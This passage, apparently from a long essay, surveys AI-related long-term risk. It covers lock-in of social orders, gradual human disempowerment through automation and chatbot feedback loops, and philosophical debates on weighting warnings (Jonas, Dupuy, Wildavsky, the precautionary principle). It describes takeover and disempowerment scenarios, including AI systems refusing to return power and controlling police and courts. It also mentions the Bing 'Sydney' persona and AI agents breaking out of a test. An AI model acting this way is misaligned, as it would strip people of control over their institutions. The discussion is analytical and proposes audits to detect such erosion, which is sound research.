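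He also questions the exception, partly because he thinks another species would probably replace humanity. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space. If both chances are 50%, somebody would live there in 75% of the cases where humans died out. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lived there. Many people who worry about the far future also want to prevent an AI takeover, even though a takeover would probably leave an AI civilisation behind. They must already believe that an event this century can make a civilisation better or worse for a very long time.

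This is a good reply to people who fear AI takeover and think the effects of everything else eventually disappear. It doesn't answer someone who thinks all effects on later civilisations eventually disappear, including those of a takeover.

MacAskill himself argued in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that ours is probably not the decisive century. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written, "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill took this to mean that a given amount of money or effort can do more expected good now than at any other time. He found some strong reasons to think this century is unusually influential, but not strong enough to make Parfit's claim likely.

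The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to spend money now or save it. At a 5% real return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Later generations may also know more. If people today have a 60% chance of spending money well and their successors would have an 80% chance, that is a reason to pass the money on. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) criticised both of MacAskill's main arguments against Parfit's claim and found MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous.

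MacAskill's earlier doubts are consistent with his later estimate. This century could settle a third of the variance and a later one half, in which case ours would not be the most influential. But the estimate weakens the case for saving, because money can't buy influence over something other people have already settled, however much it grows.

### Locking in a good order

A permanent social order would be welcome if it were good enough. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect human rights permanently and ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon that could destroy civilisation. An institution could still allow changes made in a few ways it approved of, such as through democratic votes and moral argument, while preventing coups and all other kinds of change.

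A good social order would probably be harder to keep stable than a bad one. A tyrant could ban any idea that might change his AI systems' values. A society that wanted to go on learning couldn't do that, so it would have to distinguish good reasons for changing its mind from drift or manipulation. The authors think institutions willing to pursue philosophy might all end up with similar values, in which case only closed-minded institutions could lock in whatever values they liked.

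MacAskill would like humanity to reflect for as long as it needs before making any permanent choice. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to keep the peace and stop some nations from outcompeting others during this reflection could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. Rulers have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, which gives this worry some support.

In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), MacAskill proposes starting with short periods of reflection. The leading country might pause advanced AI development for one month, and its leaders could keep extending the pause if they needed more time to think. Representatives of every country might similarly spend a month writing a constitution that would last only a year. This applies the idea of escape velocity to reflection, with each short period making room for a longer one.

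A ruler could use the same steps to stay in power, so it matters who can refuse to extend the pause. If only the leading country's government decides, it could use the pause to keep every other country behind. If every country has to agree each month, it would be hard for anyone to turn the pause into a dictatorship, but any one country could end it.

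## Losing the choice gradually

A permanent dictatorship requires a dictator who wants one, but people could also lose control of the future without anyone intending it. They could do so by continuing to hand work, as individuals and through firms and governments, to AI systems that do it better or more cheaply. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems. They think it could leave people permanently unable to command resources or influence events, which they class as an existential catastrophe.

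### Why institutions serve people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could run without human work.

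In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, even if none of them cares about her, and she has the money because somebody wants her work. If AI systems could do nearly all work more cheaply, most people would lose their main income, and firms would have less reason to make what those people want. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other tasks, but AI might take over those as well.

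Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government with AI workers and AI police might resemble a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Rentier governments depend less on their citizens and can stay in power by paying the army and the elite.

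Norway is an awkward case for this argument because it was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which shows that oil money doesn't have to ruin a democracy. But Norway has kept taxing its citizens and still needs their work, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed its people at all.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which put a rough limit on the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, an idea could spread without helping anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and companies trained later models on data that included those posts. A few lines of prompting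 can now make other companies' models behave similarly. The harm was slight, and companies usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, so the case shows how a pattern like this could spread but not that it would escape control.

People could live comfortably for a long time while losing influence. Suppose their total income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, and AI-run businesses control the rest of the income. People would be richer than before but would have only a tenth of the economy's spending power. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment could become absolute if the businesses then outbid people for land and energy, making even necessities hard to afford.

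Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. They add that companies can use their profits to influence the governments that are supposed to restrain them, as tobacco firms did for decades. A payment that parliament votes on every year would probably give a government more leverage over citizens than shares they own outright, although a government with a loyal AI army could take the shares.

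### Who decides

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether people still make a decision. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. Moon and Boudreaux, who work at the American policy research organisation RAND, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing with one another. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

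Take a committee of five people that decides by majority vote and starts giving votes to AI systems.

| AI members | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | With people only | With AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

With four AI members, the five people can still win a vote if they all agree. After a fifth AI joins, the people need at least one AI's vote to pass anything, though none of them has lost a seat. After a sixth joins, the AIs can decide without the people.

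Moon and Boudreaux call this mechanism AI enfranchisement. People can also lose power through disenfranchisement, when an organisation automates them out of a decision, for instance by letting software approve all small loans. The hardest mechanism to notice is agenda control, in which an AI system selects the options but has no vote. Suppose software picks three candidates out of 300 job applicants and the five committee members choose one of them. The members vote freely, but they cannot appoint any of the other 297 applicants and may never learn who they were.

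Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, has the same worry about people's private lives. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit between opting, in which a person faces a momentous choice as her own, and drifting, in which she enters a future through inertia. A student who takes up the career an AI system ranks highest may feel that she has opted when she has mostly drifted. People also drifted into careers before AI, but they followed the advice of many different parents and teachers, whereas millions of people may consult the same few models.

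In the RAND model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That alone doesn't show that people have lost control, because on the usual definitions a five-person committee that acts only unanimously also has just one minimal coalition, the whole committee. Who belongs to the coalition matters as much as how many coalitions there are. Nobody can use the model to tell how close any real institution is to the end state until somebody collects the data. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says the researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making.

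### Beliefs that come back as evidence

People could keep all their voting rights and still lose some of their choice if their opinions converged. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes how chatbots might cause this. Companies train chatbots on what people write, people adopt some of the chatbots' views, and companies then train the next version on what those people write. Someone who gives a chatbot her opinion may later hear it back, mistake the chatbot for an independent source, and count her own opinion twice.

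In the study's mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system try to estimate some quantity. The users keep making measurements, which are imprecise but not biased. They tell the AI what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports back to everyone. Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. The group is certain to miss the truth if

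*n* × *a* × *b* > 1,

and certain to reach it eventually otherwise.

An echo is multiplied by this product each time it travels from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so each echo is a quarter as strong as the last, and new measurements correct the early mistakes. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so after ten round trips an echo is about a million times as strong. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they can't offset this growth, and the group becomes very confident in conclusions based on its early errors.

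The researchers consider this a fairly weak condition, because with 100 users both weights need only exceed 0.1. They acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. This matters because if the AI averaged its users' beliefs, *a* would be 1/*n*, the number of users would cancel out, and lock-in would require *b* to be greater than 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. They might do so on a subject they knew nothing about, but probably not on everything. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

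The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and sent the summary back. The opinions came from an internet forum and concerned four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people. In one run, on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions were divided at first but had gathered near one extreme after 200 rounds. Opinions on the other topics also ended near an extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, and no copy received new evidence. The simulation shows that the loop can work through written exchanges as well as in equations, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

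The study's real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. The study measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The study also tested whether the trend turned downward when a new version of a model replaced the old one, since the new version would have learned from more recent human writing. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after all three replacements, though other measures gave a mixed result for one of them.

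Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell with each new version on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The effect was small, at about 0.11 standard deviations of the unexplained variation per new version on those two measures and on the main one. That would move a typical heavy user from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

These data can't show that anybody's beliefs changed, let alone that they became false or hard to correct. They record what people brought up, and someone may mention fewer ideas because she has started using the chatbot for routine work. A new version could also change what people ask because it is better at different tasks, whether or not it learned anything from earlier users. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and propose experiments that randomly assign some users to receive altered answers. For now, the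 feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence that it has an effect is weak.

### Whether people would push back

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes many ways a loss of influence could reinforce itself but few ways people could stop it. The main criticism of such scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* is that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

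The essay also predicts that AI will spread differently in the United States, Europe and China because their laws and institutions differ. One could then see another's mistakes in time to avoid repeating them.

This is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment will go smoothly, but resistance often fails. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, each job that AI takes over weakens the next strike. Resistance would then be most effective early, when the harm was still slight and fewer people felt a reason to resist.

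Firms compete to please customers, which gives people influence as long as they have money to spend. But competition can also reduce people's influence, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Much depends on how much output a country would lose by requiring human approval, and nobody knows whether the loss would be closer to 1% or to half. If it were 1%, the country could easily accept it, as countries already pay for courts and elections. If it were half, the country might fall too far behind its rivals to defend itself.

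Voters could also stop the process by removing the government, even if the economy no longer needed them. But an election binds a government only if soldiers and officials would refuse to serve one that ignored the result. Automating the army and police would therefore weaken elections even if nobody changed the voting laws.

A more technical objection is that if companies learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their users want, people could ask their own systems to warn them and bargain for them. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposed remedies, but they don't think obedient systems are enough. A manager's loyal AI adviser might tell her that everyone will be worse off if all firms replace their staff, but that her firm will fail if it alone refuses. She would need an agreement with the other firms, much as Swedish drivers needed a common date for changing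 sides. AI systems might help negotiate one. If they didn't, the most likely result might be that a few owners held most of the power. That would be bad for everyone else, but some people would still be in control.

### When the way back closes

Each step can be easy to undo when somebody takes it and much harder later, because others have adapted to it. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 pages of legal argument a week and starts using AI to summarise them. At first she could easily stop. But lawyers learn that length no longer matters and use AI to write documents ten times as long. To read everything herself, the judge would now have to read 10,000 pages a week. A legislature could solve this by limiting the length of documents, so the court can still go back as long as someone has the authority to make everyone change together. That would be much harder if legislators relied on the same systems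 to tell them whether there was a problem.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might lose those means. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

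Lost skills and high costs make a change hard to undo, but seldom impossible. If an agency stops training people and 8% of its trained staff leave each year, fewer than a fifth remain after 20 years. The agency could still train new staff from records, at great expense. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that below some threshold institutions would never find it worthwhile to rebuild. His simulation reaches that point in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. Those figures follow from the equations he chose, and nobody has measured such a threshold in a real institution.

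A refusal to give power back is different, because no amount of money or training would overcome it. So the steps most likely to make the whole series irreversible are those that take control of force, or the authority to replace the AI systems, away from people. A country in which AI did all the accounting, medicine and engineering could still change course if people commanded the army and could switch suppliers, but one that had automated much less, starting with its police and courts, might be unable to.

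The economy may give little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation begins and collapse only later, though before machines can do everything. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Boudreaux would look at trends inside institutions, though most of these measures are easy to misread.

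| What to measure | Worrying trend | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How often people override AI recommendations | Falling | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| How long people have for each decision | Falling | Software has taken over routine preparation |
| How many kinds of decision one AI system handles | Rising | People can still replace it easily |
| Labour's share of GDP | Falling | People own shares in the companies that gain |
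| Complexity of new laws | Rising | The subject matter is complicated |

An organisation can sometimes find out which explanation is right. Suppose officials used to reject 8 in 100 recommendations and now reject 1. Managers could insert recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the officials catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. To check for agenda control, managers could have people look for options in a sample of cases without using AI, then compare what they find with what the system offered.

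Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital or a ministry could do this by switching off an AI system for a week and having its staff do the work. If the staff couldn't manage, the organisation would find out while it could still switch the system back on and train more people.

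## Whether warnings should count for more than hopes

A hospital can switch off its AI system for a week to find out whether its staff still manage without it, but nobody can run that kind of test on a permanent dictatorship or human extinction. People deciding about such dangers can only rely on forecasts, and some forecasters expect disaster while others expect enormous benefits. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when a fear and a hope are equally well founded, the fear should carry more weight.

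Jonas made his case in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979; English edition 1984). He thought earlier moral philosophers hadn't needed a rule for weighing warnings against hopes. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas 1972) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* about people who plough the earth year after year without tiring it. As long as nature could absorb whatever people did, a good person mainly had to know how to treat her neighbours, and Kant could say that ordinary intelligence was enough for that. But the effects of modern technology accumulate and often can't be reversed, and people's ability to predict them lags behind their ability to cause them. Anyone who wants to act well therefore has to decide what to do about her own ignorance.

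### Jonas's four arguments

Jonas thought that large undertakings fail more often than they succeed, because there are many ways to miss a target and only one way to hit it. Evolution can continue despite its mistakes because it moves in small steps and most mistakes harm only the organisms that carry them. Technology changes in large, fast steps, so a mistake may cause damage everywhere before anyone can learn from it.

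But the number of ways to fail doesn't show how likely failure is. Thousands of key shapes won't open a given lock, yet a locksmith cuts one that does nearly every time, because she has practised and can test the key before handing it over. The argument is therefore strong mainly for things nobody has practised, such as building a superintelligence. Even then, most failures aren't disasters. A fusion reactor that never produces cheap electricity wastes money but hurts hardly anyone.

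Jonas also argued that people who start a technology soon lose command of it. They take the first step freely, but its results push them into the next. In 1972 he described part of the mechanism: technology creates an artificial environment that takes more technology to manage, and people's success in managing it encourages them to go further. This resembles what Hughes called momentum, and history supports it as a tendency, though governments did get rid of leaded petrol and CFCs. Sewers and vaccination also became entrenched, and few people regret them, so momentum makes the first step more important whether it is good or bad. It is a reason to give the bad forecast more weight only if first steps are likely to go wrong. Jonas's claim about failure also depends on momentum, because frequent mistakes would matter much less if people could easily correct them.

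Another argument is that people already have something worth preserving. Evolution has produced beings who can act freely and take responsibility, and *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) reports that Jonas saw a supreme duty to preserve this inheritance. A patient who will die without an operation can reasonably accept a dangerous one, but a healthy person would be foolish to accept the same danger to become slightly fitter. Jonas thought humanity was more like the healthy person. In a German passage reprinted in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018), he says that people undertake great technological ventures to keep improving on what they have, not to rescue it.

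Many people are not in the healthy person's position. Nearly five million children die each year before the age of five, and their parents have little reason to want things to stay as they are. Jonas could reply that such suffering justifies taking risks but not risking everything. That reply assumes humanity would survive without the new technology. If humanity were already dying, like the first patient, refusing the operation would be reckless.

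Finally, Jonas held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, although people may risk their own lives and everyone sometimes takes risks with other people's interests. This prohibition would apply even to a project that would probably succeed, so it doesn't depend on his claims about failure and momentum. It does need a reason why humanity must continue to exist. Jonas's reason was that having purposes is good in itself, and that people's first responsibility is to make sure that beings capable of responsibility go on existing. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points to an endnote where Jonas admits that his starting point exploits "a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". Most people share that preference, so his reliance on it may not matter much in practice.

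A bigger problem is that an absolute prohibition on gambling with humanity forbids too much. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight and concluded that it couldn't. They might have made a mistake, as might anyone who argues that a new technology is safe. If any chance of catastrophe counts as gambling, the prohibition rules out doing anything new, and it also rules out doing nothing, since that has dangers too.

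Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, suggests repairing the rule by treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss, so that probabilities still count. He would keep Jonas's prohibition as a practical rule for a few dangers with a well-understood mechanism, such as climate change and nuclear war. Rendall warns that Jonas's further aim of protecting humanity's "essence" could extend the rule to many more technologies.

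Rendall also shows why a bad forecast can deserve more weight even when it is less likely to be true. A doctor can give a patient with moderate acne a drug that will relieve it, or one with a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing him. She believes the second drug would probably work better, but she should prescribe the first. This is a sounder basis for Jonas's rule than his claim about failure, because it doesn't require general pessimism about technology. But the doctor needs a rough idea of the probabilities, since she could reasonably prescribe the second drug if it killed one patient in a billion.

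AI only partly fits Rendall's restriction. Researchers have described how people might lose control of it, but nobody can calculate the danger the way physicists calculate the warming from carbon dioxide.

### The heuristics of fear

A heuristic is an aid to discovery. Jonas used the phrase "heuristics of fear" to mean that people learn what they value by imagining its loss, much as someone may hardly think about her health until she falls ill.

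The method starts with the best available forecasts of where a technology could lead. People then have to imagine the bad outcomes vividly enough to be moved by them. Dinneen contrasts this with the fear Thomas Hobbes wrote about, the fear of one's own violent death, which comes without effort. Few people naturally fear for strangers who will live in 300 years, so Jonas made it a duty to cultivate that fear. People learn what they want to protect by noticing what they recoil from. The forecasts don't have to be likely, because at this stage they are only illustrations.

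MacAskill imagines a dictatorship whose subjects sincerely support it because their rulers designed them to. Nobody in it needs to be unhappy, but many readers recoil from it anyway, which suggests that they value people's ability to judge their rulers as well as people's contentment. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas similarly thought that if our descendants lost their dignity and didn't miss it, their failure to protest would be the gravest accusation of all.

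Such reactions can mislead, though. In the 1970s the idea of "test-tube babies" horrified many people, but in vitro fertilisation has since given parents more than ten million children. Hope can also teach people what they value, as when a woman imagines a cure for her father's dementia. Jonas partly accepted this. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes his remark that the heuristics of fear is "an extremely useful first word" in the search for goodness but not the last, and notes that Jonas meant the heuristic to counterbalance hope.

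Imagining a disaster can also mislead people when they decide what to do about it. Psychologists have found that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily picture it, so someone who spends an hour imagining a catastrophe may well overestimate its chances. The method can help people decide what to protect, but they need other evidence to judge how much danger it is in.

### Treating the disaster as fated

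Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher at the École Polytechnique and Stanford, thinks that even good evidence of a disaster often fails to make people act. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he writes that "we do not believe what we know". He therefore criticises the precautionary principle for treating scientific uncertainty as the main obstacle to action.

Dupuy's best example comes from the philosopher Henri Bergson. Before Germany declared war on France in 1914, Bergson had thought the war both probable and impossible. When it came, he was struck by how easily it became real. Dupuy also cites an English researcher's observation that communities tend to recognise a danger only to the extent that they think it has a solution. This fits the history of CFCs, which governments agreed to cut when firms were close to having substitutes.

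But people do sometimes act on warnings. Organisations repaired their software before 2000, and biologists postponed experiments that had never hurt anyone. People often fail to act because they would lose money, or because they honestly disagree about the danger. Dupuy may also be too sure of what people know. He wrote in 2005 that the coming crises of energy and climate were not uncertain, and that no official scenario included a realistic way of reaching the 2040s. Solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, so some people who doubted such forecasts may have had good reasons.

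Dupuy calls his remedy "enlightened doomsaying". People normally picture the future as a tree with many branches. If a warning succeeds, they take a safe branch and the disaster never happens, which makes it hard to believe in. Dupuy asks them to treat the future as fixed and to look back at the present from a time after the disaster. Forecasters must then find a prediction that will still be true once people have reacted to it.

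A prediction can come true even when people react to it. Suppose a radio station forecasts how many cars will cross a bridge, and some drivers who hear the forecast stay away, so the actual number is 9,000 minus half the forecast. If the station forecasts 8,000 cars, only 5,000 cross. If it forecasts 6,000, exactly 6,000 cross. Dupuy's own example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, which aimed to describe a future attractive and believable enough that people would make it happen.

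If people believe a forecast of certain disaster and prevent the disaster, the forecast was false. Dupuy tries to avoid this contradiction by adding "barring an accident". The disaster stays in the future as an accident with a very small probability, and that keeps people careful. He insists that the accident is part of the future, not merely possible, and compares the result to a quantum system in two states at once. He leaves the full proof to other works.

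Part of Dupuy's idea is coherent, but that part doesn't need a fixed future. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody worries, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads people to reduce that chance by four points. A forecast of 10% is then correct, because people remove 40 points and 10 remain. That 10% is an ordinary probability in a future where the disaster may or may not happen. If Dupuy means that the disaster is fixed and that people can avert it, he seems to contradict himself.

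His advice may still work as a mental exercise. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends that a team about to start a project imagine that it has already failed and write down the reasons. The team can do this without believing that it is bound to fail. Real fatalism could do harm, since people who think nothing can save them have little reason to try.

### Warnings that look false because they worked

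Dupuy is more convincing when he argues that if people prevent a disaster, it goes on seeming impossible and their efforts look wasted. Jonas had the same worry. The Claremont Review quotes him as saying that it would be "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists later because things hadn't turned out so badly. The introduction to Jonas's *The Heuristics of Fear* says that he hoped to be the reverse of Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. He wanted people to believe his warnings and prevent what he predicted.

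It can be very hard to judge afterwards whether a warning was justified. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and programmers said this was because they had repaired software that stored years as two digits. Sceptics replied that little went wrong in countries that had spent far less, such as Italy. But those countries may have depended less on old software, and they used programs that foreign suppliers had already repaired. The work probably prevented a good deal of trouble, though some of the money was probably wasted.

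People whose warnings were simply wrong can use Jonas's defence too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, largely because farmers grew more food from new varieties of wheat and rice. Plant breeders had been working on some of these since the 1940s, so we can't give the book much credit. Anyone who claims that a warning prevented a disaster has to show that people acted on it and that the disaster would have happened if they hadn't.

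The clearest evidence that a precaution was justified comes from places that didn't take it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its American distributor supplied better evidence that it was safe. West Germany already allowed it. Thousands of German women who took it during pregnancy had children with deformed limbs, but very few American women did. Kelsey couldn't have known about this danger when she first refused, but the comparison showed that her caution was justified. We can't make such a comparison when a danger threatens the whole world.

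People then have to judge the warning before they know the outcome. A good warning includes a mechanism that others can check, as Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer did, and a list of smaller events to expect along the way. Someone who had predicted that AI agents would break out of a test could point to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A warning that everything will look fine until the disaster may be true, but nobody can check it in time.

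Listeners also need to know that the person warning them believes what she says. Jonas wondered whether it might take a tyranny, or what Plato called a noble lie, to stop people from ruining the environment. Some critics accuse him of favouring authoritarian rule. Dinneen thinks he meant these passages to frighten readers into changing voluntarily while they still could, and Franzini Tibaldeo also takes the talk of tyranny as a provocation. On either reading, Jonas took a risk, because people who suspect experts of exaggerating for the public's own good will discount what they say.

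### The case for hope

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that a society ruled by its fears would end up less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that the same activity usually brings both danger and safety. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack while running than while sitting down, but regular running lowers his overall risk. A rule against any trial that might end in error would stop him from running. Societies also learn by trial and error which technologies are dangerous and which protect people, so they stop learning this if they stop experimenting.

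Wildavsky added that wealth makes people safer. In January 2010 an earthquake in Haiti probably killed more than 100,000 people. A much stronger one hit Chile the following month and killed about 500. Chile was far richer and had enforced strict building codes, and its doctors, engineers and savings would have helped in many other disasters too. Wildavsky called this general ability to cope "resilience", and he preferred it to measures against particular dangers when people couldn't tell which danger was coming.

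Wildavsky makes a strong argument against trying to prevent every imaginable accident. His argument also weakens Jonas's contrast between a valuable inheritance and risky improvements, since much of that inheritance came from risks that earlier people took. But his method, like Collingridge's, works only for mistakes that people survive, and wealth would not help people much against a permanent dictator who controlled it.

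In 2004 the philosopher Max More turned a similar view into a rule, the proactionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Under this principle, decision-makers should rely on science rather than popular fears, consider what people would lose from a restriction, including future benefits, and deal with proven dangers before hypothetical ones. More doesn't rule out restrictions. He and Jonas differ mainly about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, because Jonas would heed the warning and More would let the inventor proceed. If Irving is right that the evidence about AI will stay inconclusive until it is too late, the choice between these defaults will largely determine whether AI is restricted in time.

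Some technologists argue more forcefully for hope. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that AI could be catastrophic, but he also suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that it might achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology that would otherwise take fifty to a hundred. His estimate is a guess about systems that nobody had built, so it is no more certain than the warnings. But if it is even partly right, delay could do great harm.

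### What people lose by waiting

Refraining also causes permanent losses, though Jonas's rule seems to treat it as the safe choice. About 60 million people die each year, and if a new technology would have saved some of them, later progress won't bring them back. Refraining could even cause a catastrophe. Rendall takes an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cuts in carbon emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarists come to power, and a nuclear war follows. If both choices could end in disaster, fear of disaster alone isn't enough to decide between them.

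Jonas could reply to the objection that people would die because of a delay. In the passage about the great ventures of technology that Gabriel reprints, he also says that only averting the greatest evil, not bringing about the greatest good, can justify staking everything other people have. The deaths during a delay are as final as any others, but the survivors could still develop the technology later, whereas nobody could after extinction.

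This reply works much better as a defence of delay than of a permanent ban. A society that gave up a valuable technology forever would lose its benefits in every later generation. If AI would have made the future far better, a permanent worldwide ban on it might itself be an existential catastrophe. The reply also depends on how much future generations matter. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and whose mother is dying, has less reason to wait.

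Jonas's exception for averting the greatest evil creates another difficulty, because people may want a dangerous technology as protection against something worse, and they then have to compare the dangers. On Ord's estimate of natural risks, waiting ten years for AI would expose humanity to about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a natural existential catastrophe that AI might have prevented. Most published estimates of the danger from AI itself are far higher. Wars and engineered diseases are a greater threat than asteroids, but AI could make wars and engineered diseases either more or less likely. Rendall makes a similar comparison in answering Manson's example. High emissions and emissions cuts could both conceivably end in ruin, but high emissions are much more likely to do so.

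### The costs of repeated alarm

People who take unlikely disasters seriously will have many false alarms, and these can do harm. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 45 million people. The epidemic never came, but roughly 1 in 100,000 of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder that the vaccine seems to have caused. Officials stopped the programme within three months.

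False alarms can also make people slower to respond to real ones. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false.

Many people remember one warning about AI as a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but sceptics could easily cite it against later warnings.

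Still, a warning isn't mistaken just because the disaster doesn't happen. Suppose experts warn about twenty unrelated dangers and correctly put the chance of each disaster at 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of the twenty will happen. If none does, the public will probably remember twenty false alarms, especially if the headlines left out the 5%.

Experts can reduce this problem by stating the probability prominently and saying in advance what evidence would lead them to withdraw the warning. The rules that followed Asilomar partly worked this way, since officials relaxed them when the feared accidents didn't happen. This let people drop the warning without admitting that it had been foolish to worry.

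## The precautionary principle and the charge that it forbids everything

Jonas's advice to give warnings more weight than hopes has a counterpart in law, the precautionary principle. It is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. West Germany built its environmental policy on an early form of the principle in the mid-1970s. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that versions had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. Sunstein thinks the strongest versions would forbid every possible decision, including doing nothing.

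### The parts of the principle

Most versions of the precautionary principle specify a threat, a state of knowledge about it and a response, and some also specify who has to prove what. The two best-known versions differ on all of these. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The other is a statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

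| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| State of knowledge | No full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Response | Governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | People should take precautionary measures |
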